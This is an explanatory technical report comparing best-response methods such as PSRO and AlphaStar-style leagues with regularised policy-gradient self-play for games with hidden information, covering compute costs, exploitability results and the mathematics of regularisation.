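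A match in July 2026 shows how much the two kinds of test differ. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game against KataGo and won the next two. Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). In the second game, Shin tried to protect his lead by settling a large part of the board early. Pelrine, a weaker player than Shin, had given an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won, because he knew which mistake it would make.

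## What best-response methods cost and whether cheaper training does as well

Testing a finished policy against a best responder requires computing one good response per seat. Training with best responses requires computing new ones in every round, and often playing thousands of matches between saved policies. Because this training takes so much computation, researchers have asked whether they can train robust agents without computing best responses.

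### The cost of one evaluation

In a small game, an exact best response takes almost no time to compute. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues could compute one in 30 microseconds if the tested policy was stored as a table. Their learned responder took 150 seconds, five million times as long, even though they had heavily optimised the program. They saw no strong reason to use a learned responder where exact calculation is practical.

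In chess and Go, where it is not, their experiments ran for a day, using 64 TPUs (Google's processors for neural networks) to play games and four more to learn from them. Each experiment took 68 TPU-days, which was too much compute for them to tune the responder's settings. They fixed bugs but otherwise reported the first run in each setting, and they checked the chess result by comparing three separate runs. Training ten responders and keeping the best, as some later studies have done in smaller games, would have taken 680 TPU-days.

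Querying the tested policy also takes computation. An exact calculation needs the policy's probabilities at every information state, and the largest game that Rudolph and colleagues made available has 27 million. A neural network can process that many states in large batches, but a program that searched for one second before each move would need 316 days on a single machine. A learned responder visits fewer states, but it has to run the tested policy repeatedly during training.

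Software can matter as much as hardware. For liar's dice with two four-sided dice per player, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds to compute an exact best response, while Rudolph and colleagues' package took 0.45 seconds on the same machine. With five-sided dice, their package took 11 seconds and OpenSpiel ran out of memory.

Tracking exploitability throughout training can take more games than the training itself. In three games with continuous movement, Bighashdel and colleagues trained three responders for each side, for 100,000 games each, and kept the best, which took 600,000 games per evaluation. Their PSRO runs used 5 million games to train responses over 50 rounds, so each evaluation added 12%. Evaluating after every round would have taken 30 million games, six times as many as the training.

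### The cost of training in rounds

PSRO pays for two things in each round: training the responses and filling in the payoff table. With n players, each response takes E games to train, so a round takes n · E games. If each player has K policies, the table has Kⁿ entries, one for every combination. With g games per entry, the round that brings each player from K − 1 policies to K requires

(Kⁿ − (K − 1)ⁿ) · g

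games for the new entries. Two players with three policies each have a table of 9 entries. A fourth policy for each raises this to 16, so there are 7 new combinations to play.

Liu and colleagues give 1,000 games per entry and 10,000 games per response as typical figures. With those numbers, a single round costs:

| Players | Policies each after the round | New entries | Games for the table | Games for the responses |
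|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 199 | 199,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 271 | 271,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 3,439 | 3,439,000 | 40,000 |

In a two-player game, filling in the payoff table starts to take more computation than training the responses when the eleventh policy is added. With four players, it takes 86 times as much at the tenth policy. Training takes a larger share in games where a response is hard to learn. In StarCraft II, for example, an exploiter could train for billions of steps before a copy was saved to the league.

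AlphaStar shows how much compute best-response training can require. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents on 32 TPUs each for 44 days, or about 16,900 TPU-days. Each agent also needed the equivalent of about 4,200 CPU cores to run 16,000 matches at once. The league had almost 900 saved players, so a full table of results between them would have had about 400,000 pairings, or 400 million matches at 1,000 per pairing.

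Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so three quarters of this hardware went to training partners. Exploiters raised the main agents' Elo by 284 points in the smaller experiments, but that doesn't show whether they were the best use of the hardware. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent separately, the full league trained four agents, compared with one in the simplest version. Training the main agent for longer might then have produced some of the gain.

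### Training without the payoff table

When Liu and colleagues timed the parts of PSRO, filling the payoff table took much longer than training the responses. Their solution is to stop playing separate matches for the table. A response already plays thousands of games against saved policies while it trains, and these results can serve as a rough substitute. The method works as follows:

1. Keep a limited window of saved policies for each player. A limit of 30 worked well in their games.
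2. Train a response against a mixture of the policies in the window, and record the results.
3. Add the response to the window and its average results to a rough payoff table.
4. If the window is full, remove the weakest policy.

To choose which policy to remove, the method computes an equilibrium of the rough table and sets aside the policies that the equilibrium uses. It repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left, then removes the least-used policy in the last group. Removing the policy with the lowest average result instead could discard a useful exploiter, as can happen in a league ranked by Elo. In Leduc poker, removing policies at random gave significantly worse results, as did letting the window grow without limit.

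Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as Liu and colleagues' method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method also reached lower exploitability in both two-player games. Computing exploitability for three players would have taken too much computation, so that comparison relied on ratings from matches. Liu and colleagues used a different version of the method in each game. In Leduc poker they added a diversity bonus, and in Goofspiel they adjusted the mixture during training to favour the policies that did best against the response. Neither addition helped in the other game, so anyone applying the method to a new game would have to test which version works.

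The main drawback is a less accurate payoff table. Many of the recorded games come from early in a response's training, when it was still weak, so the table probably understates how good the finished response is. PSRO normally computes its final mixture from this table, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the final policy is harder without an accurate one.

### Sharing games between players

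Bighashdel and colleagues reduce the number of games needed to train responses. Standard PSRO trains each player's response in separate games. Their method, joint experience best response, has all players follow their meta-strategies in one set of games and computes every player's response from that shared record. With two players, this halves the number of games.

The record may not contain the moves a best response needs. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both meta-strategies always play paper, so the record doesn't show that scissors would win.

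The simple version of the method stayed close to standard PSRO in Kuhn poker, where the record covers the whole game, but stalled at a higher NashConv in Leduc poker. Bighashdel and colleagues tried several remedies. Changing a policy only where the record had enough data helped a little, and playing a random action 10% of the time gave moderate gains. The best remedy was to have each player follow its unfinished new response half the time, so that the record covered the moves the response was likely to make. This came close to standard PSRO with half the games. Training separate responses in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games, compared with 2 million for standard PSRO.

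They also proved a guarantee. If players depart from their meta-strategies with probability δ, payoffs span a range R and each response is within ε of the best possible, then the final policies form an equilibrium to within

ε + 2Rδ

The best version uses δ = 0.5, so the bound is at least R. No player can ever gain more than R by switching, so the guarantee rules nothing out at this setting, and support for the method has to come from the experiments. The method also doesn't reduce the number of games needed to fill the payoff table. At 1,000 games per entry, a table for 100 policies per player would take 10 million games, five times as many as standard PSRO used for responses in this experiment.

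### The 2025 comparison

Both of these variants still train a response in every round. Rudolph and colleagues asked whether ordinary self-play could do as well without any. They compared seven methods on the five games for which they had built exact exploitability calculations:

| Method | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Usually worse than the policy-gradient methods, close or equal in a few cases |
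| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly poor, though some runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Regret minimisation with neural networks | Poor in every game |
| R-NaD | Self-play with a special update rule | Usually worse than the policy-gradient methods, close or equal in a few cases |
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Policy-gradient self-play | Lowest exploitability, with little difference between the three |

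Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Most researchers had treated the general-purpose algorithms PPO and PPG as weak baselines in games with hidden information. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is a similar method whose good results in 2023 prompted the comparison.

In the first stage of the experiment, the team drew 50 combinations of settings for each method by multiplying or dividing the usual values by up to eight (with a similar rule for settings that must stay below 1). They trained each of the 350 combinations three times on every game, for a total of 5,250 runs. The best of 50 combinations has usually scored well partly by luck, so in the second stage they took the five best for each method and game and ran each ten more times from new random starts, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps and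 used the same size of network. The whole study took over 345,000 CPU hours, an average of about 49 per run.

Slow progress per round probably explains part of the result. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 rounds, and exploitability was still 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.29 in the abrupt version. CFR+ reached 0.0016 and 0.0005 in the same number of rounds. Even a perfect responder would therefore not have been enough, and a learner that divided 10 million steps among 512 responses would have fewer than 20,000 steps for each.

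Training each response for longer did not make PSRO's agents harder to exploit. When the team multiplied the range of training lengths by 20, the median run in each of the four board games had an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. The better runs also got worse. In Dark Hex, for example, the 10th percentile of exploitability rose from 0.72 to 0.97. Longer training for each response leaves time for fewer responses, and a small population of good responses can still be easy to exploit.

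### How regularisation stops the cycling

Naive self-play tends to cycle in games like these. Regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from some reference policy, can prevent it. MMD's update chooses the new action probabilities π that maximise

Σ over a of π(a) · q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, ρ is the reference policy and π_t is the current policy. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term rewards good actions, the second pulls the policy towards the reference, and the third keeps each update small. PPO has counterparts to all three. It usually includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which works much like a pull towards the uniform policy.

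Matching pennies shows the effect. Both players choose heads or tails, and player one wins if the choices match. The equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Let x and y measure how far each player's probability of heads is from one half, on a suitable scale. If both players take a small step of size η towards higher payoffs,

new x = x + ηy
new y = y − ηx

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 steps. Now add a pull of strength α towards the even mix:

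new x = x + η(y − αx)
new y = y − η(x + αy)

The factor becomes (1 − ηα)² + η². With α = 0.2 this is 0.97, and after 100 steps the distance has shrunk to 22% of its starting value. If α is too small for the step size, the players still spiral outwards.

Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with entropy bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, because most users train single agents, and that much randomness usually hurts them. These low defaults may be why earlier papers found PPO weak in these games. Researchers also expected PPO to fail, so they had little reason to tune it well, and they often judged it by head-to-head scores, which are hard to interpret when agents beat each other in cycles.

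### Moving the reference policy

A fixed pull towards the uniform policy has a drawback, since the uniform policy is rarely an equilibrium. In a single decision with fixed values, the regularised optimum is

π(a) proportional to ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/α)

Suppose one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other. With a uniform reference and α = 0.2, the agent chooses the better action only 62% of the time, however long it trains. If the developer resets the reference to the current policy after each stage of training, the odds in favour of the better action grow by a factor of 1.65 per stage and reach 148 to 1 after ten stages.

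NashPG, a method from Yu and colleagues, applies this idea to policy-gradient self-play. In each stage, it trains both players with PPO and penalizes them for moving away from their reference policies. The resulting policies become the references for the next stage. NashPG stores only two policies per player regardless of the number of stages, and its code differs from ordinary PPO self-play by about 20 lines. Yu and colleagues proved that an exact version gets strictly closer to an equilibrium at every stage and converges to one. The practical version has no such guarantee because it stops each stage early and applies the penalty only in situations that come up during play.

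In Leduc poker, abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, NashPG's exploitability was as low as that of the other methods or lower, and in Kuhn poker it did about as well as they did. The table shows its average payoff in direct matches in three larger games:

| Game | Against MMD | Against PSRO | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against R-NaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | +0.008 | +0.153 | +0.119 | +0.163 |
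| No-limit Texas hold'em | +0.111 | +0.149 | +0.163 | +0.104 |
| Battleship | +0.004 | +0.092 | +0.174 | +0.107 |

The small leads over MMD in liar's dice and Battleship are within the variation between runs. The comparison with PSRO and fictitious self-play is especially useful because Yu and colleagues trained the responses in both methods with PPO. Rudolph and colleagues had used the older DQN algorithm, so the poor results could have come from either the learner or the overall method. Even with the better learner, both methods still did worse, although 25 rounds is a short run for PSRO, and studies of Leduc poker often use more than 100.

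The choice of learner matters for regularised methods too. R-NaD also resets its reference policy but updates the policy with a less common rule. When Yu and colleagues replaced that rule with PPO, the results got worse in the two small poker games but much better in larger games, where the change closed most of the gap to NashPG.

Other researchers have continued this work. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on two versions of PPO, one with a uniform reference and one whose reference is a moving average of the policy's parameters. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a variant that had over 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and MMD and used about 5% more computation.

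### Self-play in very large games

R-NaD is best known for its success in the full version of Stratego, which has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which learned by regularised self-play and used no search. It was the first program to play Stratego at human expert level. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third among expert players on the Gravon games platform and won nearly every match against earlier programs.

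More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information in seven days on only four graphics processors. They used plain policy-gradient self-play and rewarded only wins and losses. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A moving average of its parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters.

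That is 28 processor-days, compared with 16,900 for AlphaStar. The ratio does not measure how much compute a league requires, because Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II and hardware and software improved a great deal in the seven years between the two projects. The result does show that superhuman play in a strategy game with hidden information no longer requires a league.

### How far the finding reaches

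Rudolph and colleagues say they have not shown that their hypothesis holds in general. They note that four of their games are similar and that they tested only one version of each best-response method, although PSRO alone has dozens. Preliminary runs suggested that every method would have kept improving beyond 10 million steps, so a method that starts slowly might have caught up.

The methods were tuned with equal effort, but their starting points were not entirely equal. The search for the policy-gradient methods began from an entropy bonus of 0.05, which the earlier MMD study had found to work in this kind of game. The search for neural fictitious self-play began from settings meant for Leduc poker, a game thousands of times smaller, and may not have been able to reach good settings for the larger games.

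*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compared several methods on a different kind of game, a small model of a takeover auction. Its findings agree with the main result, but they also show that the choice of policy-gradient method matters. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, while neural fictitious self-play only reduced its exploitability from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 games. PPO was competitive, but its results depended on the random start, and a simpler policy-gradient method stopped improving at about 0.37.

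Other evidence favors best-response methods. In their three games with continuous movement, Bighashdel and colleagues found PSRO less exploitable than two common methods that train all agents together. This does not contradict Rudolph and colleagues' study, because neither of those two was a policy-gradient method with the strong entropy bonus they recommend. Fictitious self-play also remains in use. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for research, uses versions of it with newer learners as baselines and cites the danger of cycling in self-play.

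StarCraft II is the hardest case for sceptics of best-response training to explain. The five benchmark games last a few moves, with at most a few dozen actions per move, which is a tiny fraction of the moves and actions in StarCraft II. AlphaStar's agents also already had both kinds of regularisation, an entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the policy that imitated human players. Self-play alone still left them vulnerable to their earlier versions, and adding exploiters still helped. Exploiters may be more useful in a game that size because they find strategies that self-play would hardly ever try, which is a different problem from cycling. Nobody has run a comparison like that of Rudolph and colleagues at this scale, where its 7,000 runs would be infeasible.

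For a new two-player game of moderate size, the evidence favours starting with well-tuned, regularised self-play. It is simpler, needs less compute, and has matched or beaten the basic best-response methods in nearly every direct comparison since 2025. A league makes more sense when self-play keeps missing whole strategies and the developer has the compute to train exploiters strong enough to find them.

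### Best responses as the yardstick

The case against training with best responses relies on using best responses to test the finished policies. Rudolph and colleagues could rank seven methods because they computed an exact best response to every finished policy. Yu and colleagues trained responders against policies too large for that computation, as does *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark that compares two forms of regularised PPO with a population method. *FootsiesGym* also plays each policy against two simple fixed opponents, but notes that these matches reveal little about how the policy would perform against a dedicated adversary.

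The Stratego and Generals.io agents earned their reputations in matches against people, which say little about exploitability, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Training that uses less compute leaves more for testing an agent against opponents fitted to its policy. AlphaStar's nine exploiters used about 12,700 TPU-days, enough for 186 evaluations of the size that Timbers and colleagues ran in chess and Go. It would cover fewer evaluations in StarCraft II, where a responder would need to train for far longer than a day.
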